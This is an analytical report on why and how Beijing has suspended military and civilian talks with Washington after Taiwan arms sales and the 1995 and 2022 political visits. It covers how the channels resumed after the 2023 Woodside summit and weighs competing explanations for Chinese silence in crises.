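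The evidence that talks continued through those years is thinner than for the earlier cases, because few people record a meeting that takes place as planned. The best Chinese statement is in Guo (2022), *中美两军关系至少四次因台湾问题跌入谷底* ("China-US military relations have hit bottom at least four times over Taiwan"), a *Global Times* article. Guo wrote that the two militaries had held their regular consultations basically on schedule over the previous ten years, whatever their disputes. Guo also argued that Pelosi's visit had wrecked a maturing relationship, and so had a reason to make the preceding decade look calm. But the Congressional Research Service also judged in 2021 that Beijing was cutting back ties less often.

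Beijing's actions in autumn 2018 are harder to classify. After Washington sanctioned the Chinese military's procurement department for buying Russian weapons, Beijing cut short its navy chief's visit to the United States and postponed a meeting between the two countries' joint staffs. After Washington approved a $330 million sale of aircraft parts to Taiwan, Beijing refused a US port call in Hong Kong, The Diplomat reported. It then pulled out of a ministerial dialogue planned for mid-October. Because the sanctions came first and a trade war was under way, the arms sale explains at most the refusal of the port call.

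The largest package came on 17 December 2025, when Donald Trump's administration notified Congress of eight arms sales to Taiwan worth over $11.1 billion, according to the US-Taiwan Business Council's *USTBC Comments on Eight Arms Sales to Taiwan*. About three-quarters of the money was for rocket launchers, their missiles, and self-propelled howitzers. The total was more than the Biden administration had approved for Taiwan in four years, according to DeCamp's (2026) article for the anti-interventionist site Antiwar.com, *During Taiwan Visit, Rep. McCaul Says He’s ‘Confident’ Trump Will Advance Massive*.

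DeCamp reports that China responded with large military drills around Taiwan, which began before the end of the month. No source records that China stopped any standing talks. The U.S. and Chinese militaries held their Defense Policy Coordination Talks that December, and the MMCA and the working group on crisis communications both met in 2026.

The drills also put pressure on Taiwan's government. In 2014, Kan pointed out that Beijing had never retaliated against Taiwan for requesting or buying American weapons, only against the United States for selling them. By 2025, Beijing was responding to a sale by sending ships and aircraft around Taiwan.

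### Arms control talks and a refused meeting in 2024

Between those two periods, Beijing stopped a civilian channel and blamed arms sales. US and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on nuclear arms control in almost five years on 6 November 2023. On 17 July 2024, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian announced that China had decided to "hold off" discussing another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan. He said that China would remain in contact on arms control if Washington respected China's core interests and created the "necessary conditions" (Liang 2024, *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*).

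In 2008 and 2010, Beijing postponed military contacts as well as meetings on arms control and nonproliferation. In July 2024 it stopped the arms control and nonproliferation talks, but military talks continued. The two defence ministers had met in Singapore only weeks before, and senior commanders spoke by video that September.

The size of the sales does not explain the halt. Between the November talks and Lin's announcement, Washington notified Congress of four sales that Liang lists: electronics for $300 million and $75 million, aircraft parts for $300 million, and drones and loitering munitions for $360 million. They total just over $1 billion, about an eighth of the F-16 sale of 2019. Congress had also approved $2 billion in military financing for Taiwan that April, which may have mattered more to Beijing than any single sale.

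Beijing had stopped engaging months before July. In March 2024 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, told senators that China had declined follow-up meetings and had given no "substantive" reply to US proposals for reducing risk, according to The Spokesman-Review's *China suspends nuclear talks with the U.S. over Taiwan arms sales*. By then, only the two electronics sales, worth $375 million, had gone to Congress. Lin's announcement looks more like a public reason for an existing refusal than a response to the June sales. The State Department's spokesman, Matthew Miller, offered another explanation, that China was following Russia in treating arms control as impossible while other disputes lasted.

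Beijing again refused military talks that November, when defence minister Dong Jun declined an offer from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, to meet at a regional summit in Laos. Beijing cited arms sales. The timing was consistent with that explanation, as Washington had notified Congress of about $2 billion in radars and air-defence systems less than a month earlier.

A senior US defence official nevertheless doubted that this was Beijing's real reason. Robertson (2024) reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that the official recalled other reasons Beijing had given in recent years for not talking, including sanctions, the Chinese balloon that the United States shot down in 2023, and Pelosi's visit. The official had some interest in making the refusal look arbitrary, because Beijing had just turned down the US defence secretary. Still, Xi Jinping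 met Joe Biden in Peru that same week, and Biden said that the two militaries were talking regularly at several levels. The MMCA also met that month. If Beijing was punishing the United States for the October sale, it did so only by refusing one meeting and possibly by not answering the request soon afterwards for a call between the top officers.

### How often does a large sale lead to a suspension?

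The table lists every package of at least $1 billion since 2008. Each package combines notifications that reached Congress within a week of each other, and its value is the sum of the amounts in those US notices.

| Notified | Value | What Beijing stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2008 | $6.5 billion | Senior visits, port calls, nonproliferation meetings, a disaster-relief exchange | Nearly 5 months |
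| January 2010 | $6.4 billion | Scheduled military visits and vice-ministerial security talks; later refused Gates | 8 months to working talks, over 11 to Gates's visit |
| September 2011 | $5.9 billion | One commander's visit, two exercises and a band tour; policy talks went ahead | 9 to 13 months for three of the four |
| December 2015 | $1.8 billion | Nothing known | – |
| June 2017 | $1.4 billion | Nothing known | – |
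| July 2019 | $2.2 billion | Nothing known | – |
| August 2019 | $8 billion | Nothing known | – |
| October 2020 | $4.2 billion | Nothing known | – |
| September 2022 | $1.1 billion | Military talks already cut over Pelosi's visit | – |
| October 2024 | $2 billion | One meeting of defence ministers | A single refusal; MMCA met the next month |
| December 2025 | $11.1 billion | Nothing known | – |

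The September 2022 sale cannot count either way, because Beijing had already cut the main talks a month earlier. Beijing suspended a broad set of talks after two of the ten remaining packages. The count rises to four if the 2011 postponements and the 2024 refusal are also treated as suspensions.

These figures depend on the start date and on which cases are counted. If the count began in 2007, when the PLA refused that year's MMCA meeting, it would show three broad suspensions in 11 packages, or 27 percent. The table excludes the July 2024 halt in arms control talks because no single large sale preceded it. Treating the missed MMCA session of December 2020 as a response to that October's package would add one more suspension.

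The list of sales may have gaps. The Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University, found two major sales, of 18 rocket launchers and 100 Patriot interceptors, whose notices appeared only in the Congressional Record because the sales modified older deals. If Beijing did not stop talks over the missing sales, the share of sales that led it to do so is lower than the table shows.

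A list that contains only suspensions gives a very different impression. Guo names four low points in military relations over Taiwan: the 1995–96 crisis, the 2008 and 2010 arms sales, and Pelosi's visit. Both sales on that list were followed by suspensions, a rate of 100 percent, but the other eight packages are missing because nothing dramatic enough followed them. The list therefore can't show how likely a suspension is after the next sale, since that estimate must also count the sales after which Beijing didn't suspend talks.

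Ten cases are too few for a precise rate. If every package had the same independent chance of leading to a suspension, two suspensions in ten packages would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 56 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the packages were not independent, because the same leaders decided on several of them and remembered what had happened the last time.

The order of the cases is more informative than the average, because both broad suspensions followed the first two of the ten packages. If the two suspensions had fallen at random among the ten sales, the chance of this order would be one in 45. Striking patterns are easy to find after looking at the data, so this calculation doesn't prove that Beijing changed its practice after 2010, but it is consistent with that view. The value of a package predicts little about whether Beijing will stop talks. The packages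 of 2019 and 2025 were both larger than those of 2008 and 2010, and neither is known to have stopped talks.

Counting from the day of notification also misses any talks that Beijing withholds beforehand to prevent a sale. eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026) reported in October that a $14 billion package was still on hold. Beijing has already refused a visit by Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief.

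## What did Beijing cut after Pelosi's 2022 visit to Taiwan, and how did the talks return?

Beijing has also broken off talks over political visits between the United States and Taiwan, which it objects to because they imply that Washington regards Taiwan as separate from China. A trip to the United States by Taiwan's president in 1995 and Nancy Pelosi's trip to Taiwan in August 2022 both led to long breaks.

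### The precedent of 1995–96

On 22 May 1995 Bill Clinton agreed to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, make a private visit to Cornell University, where Lee had studied. Less than two weeks earlier, State Department officials had warned that such a visit would have "serious consequences for U.S. foreign policy". But the House had voted for the visit by 396 to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 1, according to *China-U.S. Relations*, a Congressional Research Service chronology (Dumbaugh 2000).

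Beijing began retaliating before Lee arrived. On 26 May it postponed its defence minister's trip to the United States. Two days later it put off talks on nuclear cooperation and missile technology, and delayed visits by two American officials, including the director of the US arms control agency. This was Beijing's fourth step in a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Halts Talks With U.S. Over Taiwan Dispute*. The Christian Science Monitor reported in *A Class Reunion That Might Shake US Ties With China* that Western diplomats in Beijing still considered the retaliation fairly mild.

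Beijing's response became harsher after Lee's visit to the United States in early June 1995. It withdrew its ambassador on 16 June and delayed accepting a new American one. It also suspended talks on security, nonproliferation and human rights, according to the Pentagon news story *U.S. Expanding Military Exchanges With China* (Kozaryn, 1995). In August the PLA held ten days of naval exercises and missile firings in the Taiwan Strait.

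The two governments repaired diplomatic relations before resuming high-level military visits. Secretary of State Warren Christopher met the Chinese foreign minister in Brunei in August 1995. Beijing then accepted the new US ambassador and sent its own back to Washington. Clinton and Jiang Zemin met in New York on 24 October. In mid-November Joseph Nye, an assistant secretary of defence, made the first high-level military visit to China since the break, just under six months after Beijing had postponed its defence minister's trip.

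The most dangerous part of the crisis came after senior military contact resumed in November 1995. Beijing expelled a US military attaché in January 1996, and in March it began firing missiles off Taiwan's coast. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area.

### Before Pelosi's visit

Beijing's reaction was relatively muted when Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 1997, according to *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Shattuck, 2026). Pelosi was the next Speaker to visit. She had planned to go in April 2022 but caught COVID-19, which gave Beijing about four more months to prepare.

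American officials and analysts interviewed for *The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) thought this explained how quickly Beijing acted in August. A US institute and a Shanghai institute affiliated with the Chinese government conducted the study jointly. They interviewed more than a dozen Americans and a similar number of Chinese, all unnamed.

The two governments were talking often that summer. The defence ministers met in Singapore on 10 June and the two top military officers spoke by video on 7 July, as Guo noted. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping spoke by telephone on 28 July. The people Scobell and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what that call had settled. Some of the Chinese interviewees believed it would not have taken place unless both sides had agreed that Pelosi would not visit Taiwan. Some of the Americans thought Biden had made clear that he would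 not stop her.

On 4 August Washington also announced that it was postponing a scheduled test of an intercontinental missile to avoid raising tensions. The Chinese interviewees did not recognise this as a message until much later.

Pelosi was in Taipei on 2 and 3 August. The PLA began large exercises around the island on the 4th and fired missiles over it. On the 5th, Beijing announced that it was cutting talks with the United States.

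### The eight measures of 5 August 2022

In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China's Foreign Ministry listed eight measures in a single short statement. It used the word "canceling" for the first three, all military, and "suspending" for the other five:

1. Talks between theatre commanders, cancelled. Beijing had never publicly mentioned these calls before, according to Guo.
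2. The Defense Policy Coordination Talks, cancelled. Beijing had not called off this yearly meeting before, according to the South China Morning Post's *What defence dialogues did Beijing cancel after Pelosi's Taiwan trip*.
3. MMCA meetings, cancelled. Both this forum and the policy talks had last met in 2021, by video.
4. Cooperation on sending back illegal immigrants, suspended. This concerned Chinese citizens who had entered the United States illegally. In 2021 a State Department official had said that China was becoming more willing to discuss such cases.
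5. Legal assistance in criminal matters, suspended. The Diplomat expected Beijing also to stop discussing the cases of Americans whom it had detained or barred from leaving China.
6. Cooperation against transnational crime, suspended.
7. Counternarcotics cooperation, suspended. Washington wanted China to curb exports of the chemicals that drug gangs use to make fentanyl, a synthetic opioid and the leading cause of death among Americans aged 18 to 49.
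8. Talks on climate change, suspended. Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, had gone to China twice in 2021. The two countries together produced nearly 40 percent of the world's fossil-fuel emissions.

The English wording follows the Chinese closely. The Chinese text, which the China Aerospace Studies Institute printed beside a translation in *ITOW* (2022), uses *quxiao* (cancel) for the military items and *zanting* (stop temporarily) for the rest. The ministry did not explain the difference in its statement, so outsiders had to interpret it.

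The Diplomat took "suspension" to mean that the climate talks might return, and considered the loss of the cancelled military talks more dangerous. The anonymous PLA researcher who saw "no possibility" of the military talks resuming made the same distinction between suspended and cancelled talks. Zhou Bo, a retired PLA officer at Tsinghua University, was less categorical. He told Jiang that the three military measures were "unprecedentedly strong", but told Guo that relations between great powers have some flexibility and that there is a limit to how far they can deteriorate.

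Beijing's choice of verbs may owe as much to ordinary Chinese usage as to anger, since a government cancels a meeting but suspends cooperation. The three military items it canceled were all events: a call that the two sides would have to arrange, and two sets of meetings. Four of the five items it suspended were continuing cooperation between police forces, courts and other agencies. The fifth, climate talks, fits this reading less well because those talks were also a series of meetings. In its favor, Beijing never ended the MMCA itself, and the policy talks later resumed under their old name.

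The Chinese experts in the study by Scobell and colleagues saw the "three cancellations" and "five suspensions" as a single response rejecting the Biden administration's idea that the two countries could compete in some areas and cooperate in others. China's defence ministry also defended the cancellations without separating them from the rest of Beijing's response. On 8 August it called the countermeasures "a necessary warning", according to the South China Morning Post's *China 'justified' in cancelling defence talks with US*.

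### What Beijing left off the list

Beijing did not suspend economic and trade talks. It wanted Biden to lift Donald Trump's tariffs on Chinese goods (Knickmeyer, Rising and Miller, 2022, *China cuts off vital U.S. contacts over Pelosi Taiwan visit*). It did cut talks on climate and fentanyl, which were priorities for Biden. The selection suggests that Beijing considered which side would miss each set of talks more, although the MMCA talks and theatre commanders' calls, which it also cut, protected Chinese crews as well as American ones.

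Beijing also kept its ambassador in Washington, unlike in 1995. The White House had summoned him on 4 August to protest against the military exercises, so the two governments could still pass messages through their embassies.

The list did not include the Defense Telephone Link or calls between the two countries' top officers either. On 5 August a White House spokesman, John Kirby, said some channels between military officials remained open. A Chinese military expert told Guo the same, and said the two sides could still use the defence ministries' hotline in an emergency.

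The equipment still worked, but Politico reported that week that senior Chinese officers had not returned calls from Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, and General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. China's defence ministry did not confirm the report. It replied that communication between the two militaries required sincerity, and accused Washington of creating a crisis while claiming to want to manage one.

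Austin spoke to his Chinese counterpart during the gap, in late 2022, according to *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks* (Robertson, 2024). Shattuck therefore goes too far in writing that the three cancellations kept American defence leaders from communicating with their counterparts "for years", but he is right that none of the three cancelled channels operated again in 2022 or 2023.

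### The balloon and the refused call

Biden and Xi met in Bali in November 2022, three months after Pelosi's visit. They announced that their governments would resume a range of the talks Beijing had shut down, according to a news report carried by the Nepali site Setopati. Secretary of State Antony Blinken was due to visit Beijing in early February 2023.

Before Blinken could leave, a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, while Beijing called it a civilian airship for weather research. Washington called off the trip, and on 4 February US forces shot the balloon down.

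Immediately afterwards, the Pentagon asked for a call between Austin and the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined. Ratner (2023), a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate about the refusal five days later and said that lines of communication between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this".

On the same day, 9 February, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman confirmed the request and said China had refused it because the United States, by using force against the balloon, "did not create the due atmosphere" for the two militaries to talk (Mo, 2023, *China rejects US call for phone talks*). He did not cite Taiwan, and Beijing had not added the ministers' line to its August list of cancelled talks. US officials could not have predicted from that list which calls their counterparts would take.

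### The dispute over Li Shangfu

Wei's successor, General Li Shangfu, was under US sanctions for his earlier role in buying weapons for the Chinese military. Beijing said he would not speak to Austin while the sanctions were in force. American officials did not accept this as a good reason to refuse.

Beijing rejected Austin's request to meet Li at a security conference in Singapore in June 2023, and the two only shook hands. Ratner later complained that China had "declined multiple invitations" for talks with Austin, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and other officials, the South China Morning Post reported.

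The sanctions cannot explain the whole gap, because Beijing had cancelled the three military channels, ignored calls in August 2022 and refused the balloon call before Li became minister. Wu Qian, a Chinese spokesman, cited new US military aid to Taiwan and American patrols in the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea as well as the sanctions, according to the South China Morning Post's *China spells out 'obstacles' to resuming high-level military talks with the US*. Wu also said that a Chinese officer had met American counterparts at a regional gathering, so Beijing was not refusing all military contact.

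Li held the post only briefly before Admiral Dong Jun replaced him amid an anti-corruption purge of the Chinese military. Dong was not under sanctions, so Austin could speak to him without either government having to give way on the sanctions against Li.

### The bargain at Woodside

Biden and Xi met again on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), they welcomed the return of senior military communication, the defence policy talks, the MMCA meetings and cooperation against drugs. They also said calls between theatre commanders would resume, and agreed that their governments should talk about the risks of AI.

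In exchange for the drug agreement, the US Commerce Department removed the Chinese police ministry's Institute of Forensic Science from its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations named on it, the day after the summit. Washington had listed the institute in 2020 over alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities. The entry included the address of China's National Narcotics Laboratory, according to *US removes Chinese institutions from 'Entity List' over narcotics* (Yu, 2023), an article in the state-run *Global Times*.

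The Cyprus Mail (2023) reported the day before the summit that China had long questioned why Washington expected its help with fentanyl while restricting the institute. It also cited a source who said the United States was ready to lift the restrictions, so the two sides had evidently prepared the exchange before their presidents met. The exchange also needed wide agreement within the US government. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Removal* (2023), the committee of departments responsible for the list can add an organisation by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

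A senior US official told reporters that, in return, China would act against specific companies that made the chemicals for fentanyl (Al Jazeera, *Biden hails 'real progress' after four hours of talks with China's Xi*). Beijing also warned its companies against selling those chemicals or the equipment for making the drug (South China Morning Post, *US-China relations*).

State Department spokesman Matthew Miller called the listing "a barrier to achieving cooperation" and said that removing it was appropriate given what China was willing to do (Ching, 2023, *US Lifts Sanctions on Chinese Institute to Seek Fentanyl Cooperation*). Chinese coverage presented the removal as Washington correcting its own mistake. Rayhan Asat, a Uyghur human rights lawyer, told Ching that fentanyl was a grave concern but so was the treatment of the Uyghurs.

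Beijing had stopped drug cooperation over Pelosi's visit, but the concession it received was unrelated to Taiwan. The institute had already been on the list for about two years when Pelosi landed in Taipei. This is the clearest case of Washington giving something up to restore talks after 2022, though it does not by itself show that the suspension produced the concession.

The United States is not known to have made a comparable concession to restart the military talks. Xi said they would resume on the basis of "equity and respect". Biden reassured him that US policy on Taiwan had not changed, which was not a new promise. In April 2024 a senior US defence official said of the Chinese, "They're not asking us for anything in return for holding the exchanges", and added that Washington was not offering anything either. The Pentagon had a reason to deny making concessions, but nothing in the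 White House's account contradicts the official's claim.

### When each channel resumed

The military contacts came back over the ten months after Woodside:

- In December 2023 General C.Q. Brown, who had succeeded Milley, spoke to his Chinese counterpart.
- In early January 2024 the Defense Policy Coordination Talks met in Washington.
- By 5 April officers responsible for operations in the Pacific had met. These were almost certainly MMCA talks, because the policy talks had already resumed and the theatre commanders had not yet spoken.
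- On 16 April Austin and Dong held their first call, which ended a gap of more than 15 months between the ministers.
- In September Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of US Indo-Pacific Command, spoke to General Wu Yanan of the PLA's Southern Theater Command.

Only three of these five steps restored a channel on Beijing's list. The table measures each gap from the announcement of 5 August 2022 to the first known contact. If no contact has a known date, the gap runs to the latest point at which talks could have resumed.

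| Channel | Beijing's word | Return | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theatre commanders' talks | Cancelled | September 2024 | About 25 months |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | Cancelled | Early January 2024 | 17 months |
| MMCA meetings | Cancelled | Early April 2024 | 20 months |
| Repatriation of illegal immigrants | Suspended | Date not established | Unknown |
| Legal assistance in criminal matters | Suspended | Date not established | Unknown |
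| Cooperation against transnational crime | Suspended | Date not established | Unknown |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | Suspended | Agreed 15 November 2023; working group launched January 2024 | 15 months to the agreement, 17 to the working group |
| Climate talks | Suspended | Before 15 November 2023 | At most 15 months |

Among the five channels with a known date, the climate talks resumed first and the theatre commanders' talks last. When Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the others, they also welcomed "recent positive discussions" between their climate envoys, which had already taken place. The gap in climate talks may have been much shorter than 15 months if they were among the talks announced in Bali.

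The order in which the talks returned could change if dates emerge for the other three, on repatriation, legal assistance and transnational crime. The White House did not mention these in its account of Woodside, but they may have resumed by then. Joint police work on drug cases was under way by September 2026. The MMCA's place in the order is also debatable. If it returned with the yearly meeting of November 2024 rather than the April session, its gap was 27 months and it came back last.

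The presidents restored the military and narcotics talks on the same day, a little over 15 months after Beijing had stopped them. The differences between these talks arose afterwards, while officials arranged the first sessions, which took about eight weeks for the policy talks, nearly five months for the MMCA and about ten months for the theatre commanders. So although the cancelled talks took longer to return than the two suspended channels with known dates, this is weaker evidence than it seems that "cancelled" was the more serious word.

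Even the shortest of the three military gaps, 17 months, was about twice as long as the wait for working talks after the January 2010 arms sale. The balloon explains part of the difference because it upset relations just as some talks were due to resume, so the full gap cannot be read as Beijing's intended punishment for the visit alone.

The restored channels have lasted. According to the White House, Biden and Xi reviewed the progress of the military and narcotics talks a year after their Woodside summit. Shattuck notes that the military meetings continued into Trump's second term.

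## Why does Beijing stop talking when a crisis begins?

Beijing's response has varied, so an explanation that fits one case may not fit another. Chinese officials left US calls unanswered for most of a day after the collision of April 2001, and they published a formal list of measures after Nancy Pelosi's visit in August 2022. They are not known to have stopped any talks after most of the large arms sales since 2011. Analysts have offered five main explanations, and Chinese officials give their own.

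### Beijing's own account

Chinese officials say Washington destroys the conditions for dialogue. In September 2018, after Beijing cut short a military visit and postponed a meeting, defence ministry spokesman Ren Guoqiang said the United States "should bear full responsibility" for the harm to military ties, The Diplomat reported. In May 2021 another spokesman, Tan Kefei, said Washington "should not claim that it wants to set up a hotline" while it kept adding to its forces in the region, as Haenle recounts.

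The Biden administration often called for "guardrails", its term for channels and rules that would keep rivalry from turning into war. In July 2022, according to The Diplomat, Zhao Lijian of the Foreign Ministry replied that the relationship already had guardrails in the three joint communiqués on which the two governments base their relations. He was referring mainly to what those documents say about Taiwan. *Risky Competition* (2022), a report by the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, quotes a Chinese analyst who put the military version of the argument more bluntly: "Don't come, and then it will be safe".

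These statements show that Chinese officials want a political settlement first and think safety will follow from it. American officials want safety rules that work without one. But the official account does not explain why Beijing stops talks on some occasions and not others. After the record arms package of December 2025, *Pacific Dialogue*, an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, complained that Washington was promising more military channels while selling Taiwan more weapons. The grievance was much the same as in 2010, but this time the military talks continued.

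### Do guardrails make US operations easier?

Several American analysts think Beijing has a more specific reason to distrust guardrails. If rules and hotlines make it safer for US ships and aircraft to operate near China, the US military may operate there more often. Freeman and McFarland compare such arrangements to seat belts for drivers who speed. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because they are protected from the consequences. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in the Biden White House, writes in *The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen* (Foreign Affairs, 2025) that Beijing sees a code of conduct as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for Washington. The PLA seldom operates near the United States, so it would gain less from the same rules.

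In *Why China Won't Talk With America's Military* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Sun argues that Beijing wants American officers to feel uneasy and to ask for reassurance they don't get, in the hope that they will pull back from China's coast. On this view, the silence is useful to Beijing apart from any offence that prompted it.

Chinese writing on crises partly supports this explanation. *The Evolution of Interstate Security Crisis-Management Theory and Practice in China* (Johnston 2016) found that Chinese specialists had largely adopted American principles of crisis management, including the advice to communicate with an adversary "clearly and constantly". Hu Ping, a PLA officer, brought many of these ideas to China in the early 1990s, and some of his colleagues thought his work too Western.

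But Johnston also found PLA writers who argued that uncertainty makes an adversary cautious. Some wanted China, as the weaker country, to reveal less so that the United States would overestimate China's strength. Wang Yong of the PLA's National Defense University and a co-author held that the usual principles stop applying once a crisis threatens "core interests". These include Taiwan, so in their view the advice to keep communicating would not apply in a Taiwan crisis, when Washington would most want China to follow it.

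Other Chinese scholars treat escalation as part of managing a crisis. *How Beijing Approaches Crisis Management*, by Hsiao, Cho and Wuthnow, discusses two of them, Zhang Tuosheng and Chen Xiancai. Both think the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96 was well managed, because they believe China's show of force deterred further moves towards independence without starting a war. Zhang calls this "fighting without breaking". Wuthnow cautions that these scholars are civilians and that China's generals may not share their views. The Chinese security experts Haenle spoke to in 2021 were divided over military talks. Some saw them as an unwelcome endorsement of US operations, while Yang Yi, a former head of strategic studies at the National Defense University, wanted high-level exchanges to resume.

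The best evidence that Beijing weighs the risk before deciding whether to talk is a case from 2020, when it did talk. That July, a theory began to spread in Beijing that Donald Trump would attack Chinese outposts in the South China Sea to help his re-election. American officials, including General Mark Milley, used the Defense Telephone Link to say that no attack was coming. According to the International Crisis Group, Chinese officials told them the information was extremely important. In late October, a Chinese defence spokesperson publicly dismissed the rumours. The link carried seven high-level calls that year, compared with two in 2017.

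Sources differ on who started the conversation. Sun writes that China frequently reached out, while the International Crisis Group describes American officials noticing China's alarm and responding to it. Either way, Beijing wanted reassurance when it thought it might be attacked. In February 2023, when only Washington was anxious to talk about the balloon, Beijing refused the call.

### A cheap way to object

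Beijing gives up little by suspending talks. It doesn't have to move ships or lose trade, and it can reverse the decision with a telephone call. It can also make the suspension larger or smaller by choosing which meetings to cancel. The International Crisis Group quotes an article on US-China military relations by the Chinese scholar Yao, which calls cancelling a meeting "a low-cost but highly indicative policy tool". Johnston notes that Wang Yong also lists suspending diplomatic ties among the tools that can sometimes help in a crisis.

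If Beijing suspends talks mainly to send a message, we would expect it to announce the suspension and choose channels that Washington values. We would also expect it to be willing to resume talks without getting everything it asked for, since the suspension has already sent the message. This fits what happened after January 2010, when Beijing demanded that the United States end its arms sales to Taiwan. The talks resumed without any such promise.

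If Beijing suspends talks because it loses almost nothing by doing so, it should suspend them nearly every time it has an objection. It does not, which weakens this explanation. A suspension shows that Beijing is angry, but it is poor evidence that Beijing would fight, because a government that was bluffing could suspend talks just as easily.

### Waiting for a decision at the top

Beijing may also go silent without hostile intent, because officers and diplomats in China's political system are not allowed to speak for the government until its leaders have settled a position. Freeman and McFarland add that a junior official who contacted a foreign government on his own could be accused of being under foreign influence. In their account, nobody wants to answer the phone until the leadership has decided what to say, which can take days.

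The procedure for military calls adds to the delay. An American request to use the Defense Telephone Link goes through the Central Military Commission's Office for International Military Cooperation rather than straight to the Chinese officer concerned. Under the rules, each government should request a call at least 48 hours ahead and answer a request within 24 hours, so the link provides secure, scheduled calls and was not designed for immediate ones.

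Johnston reports that Chinese specialists have criticised their government's slowness, complaining that departments sent problems to the top without worked-out options, so leaders had to debate what was at stake and how far to trust the information before they could choose a response. Leaders also had to reach a consensus. Beijing created a national security committee under Xi Jinping in 2013 partly to fix this, but in mid-2015 Chinese contacts told Johnston that it was not yet fully working.

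Xi's greater personal control has not clearly made Beijing reply faster. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for American officials, warns that subordinates may hide bad news from him and that separate military and civilian reporting lines still slow the response. The manual, which draws on more than 15 years of crisis simulations and dialogues with Chinese participants, advises Americans not to treat early silence as a hostile act.

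The same problem arose in a smaller incident at sea in 2016, when a Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone. According to Freeman and McFarland, the vessel's crew acknowledged US radio requests to return it, then ignored them. The radio worked, but perhaps nobody on board had the authority to negotiate.

### Anger at home

Leaders who take a firm position in public may suffer politically if they back down, which political scientists call an audience cost. According to the International Crisis Group, one of Beijing's aims in 2001 was to avoid looking weak to the Chinese public. Both governments stated their positions publicly before consulting each other or knowing all the facts, which made a private compromise harder.

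If leaders stay off the telephone because they fear public anger, they should still be willing to use quieter means. They used them in both early crises, when letters and ambassadors got through but telephone calls did not. Johnston also says Beijing tends to want the other government to accept responsibility before China acts to calm a dispute. Some Chinese analysts told him that such moral claims are often meant for a domestic audience.

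Nobody has measured Chinese public anger consistently across these cases, and the government does much to shape it. PLA texts call for actively guiding public opinion during a crisis. Officials can therefore cite public anger that they themselves encouraged, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it limited their choices.

### Fear of looking weak

A willingness to talk may also look like weakness to the adversary. In *The Costs of Conversation*, the political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that leaders at war agree to direct talks only when the strategic costs are low. Those costs depend on how likely the enemy is to see an offer to talk as weakness, and on how well the enemy could act on that belief by escalating, intensifying or prolonging the war.

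The Korean War is one of Mastro's main cases. From October 1950 to July 1951, Beijing would negotiate only if the talks also covered Taiwan and China's seat at the United Nations. It dropped both conditions in July, and talks began on the 10th. Mastro's briefing *Talking to the Enemy* (2019) attributes the change to talks having become less risky for Beijing. Washington had replaced General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to escalate, American support for the war was fading, and a fifth Chinese campaign had shown that the army could still fight. Even then, Beijing let the Soviet Union suggest the talks and accepted only after the United States had agreed to them.

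Refusing to talk is common in wars. In a roundtable on Mastro's book (Goldstein, Fearon and colleagues, *Roundtable XII-6*, 2021), James Fearon cites a count of 93 wars between states from 1816 to 2007 in which talks took place on only 17 percent of the days of fighting. He finds Mastro's argument persuasive but notes that four case studies cannot establish a general rule.

Mastro does not claim that the theory covers crises. In her reply to the reviewers, she wrote that crises and wars are "fundamentally different" because governments decide under the threat of force in a crisis and under its actual use in a war. Agreeing to talk while an enemy is bombing can look like surrender, which the enemy might exploit by escalating. Taking a call about a balloon looks less like surrender, and there was no war for an American defence secretary to escalate.

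Part of the idea still applies. Sun thinks Beijing sees answering the hotline as a sign of weakness, and the International Crisis Group suggests that Chinese officials may avoid calling first because they think doing so means accepting blame. Mastro's point about preconditions also fits the peacetime record, since Beijing has set demands and then talked even though they weren't met.

Autumn 2020 is the main problem for the explanation that Beijing stops talking to avoid looking weak. Beijing then feared an American attack, and a government worried mainly about looking weak should have been least willing to talk, but it accepted reassurance. August 2022 also doesn't fit well. Beijing cut the talks the day after the PLA fired missiles over Taiwan, when the show of force should have made it safer to talk without seeming timid.

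### Which explanation fits which case?

The table sets each explanation against the three kinds of behaviour.

| Explanation | Silence within hours | Formal list days later | Large arms sale, no talks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington destroys the conditions for talks | Possible | Fits | Does not fit |
| Guardrails encourage US operations | Possible | Fits the military items only | Predicts little, since a sale is not an operation near China |
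| Cheap signal | Poor fit, since nobody announces it | Fits well | Fits only if Beijing prefers another signal |
| No authority to speak yet | Fits well | Does not fit | Fits, since Beijing has time to prepare |
| Anger at home | Possible | Possible | Fits only if the public cares less about sales |
| Fear of looking weak | Possible | Poor fit | Fits, since routine meetings reveal little |

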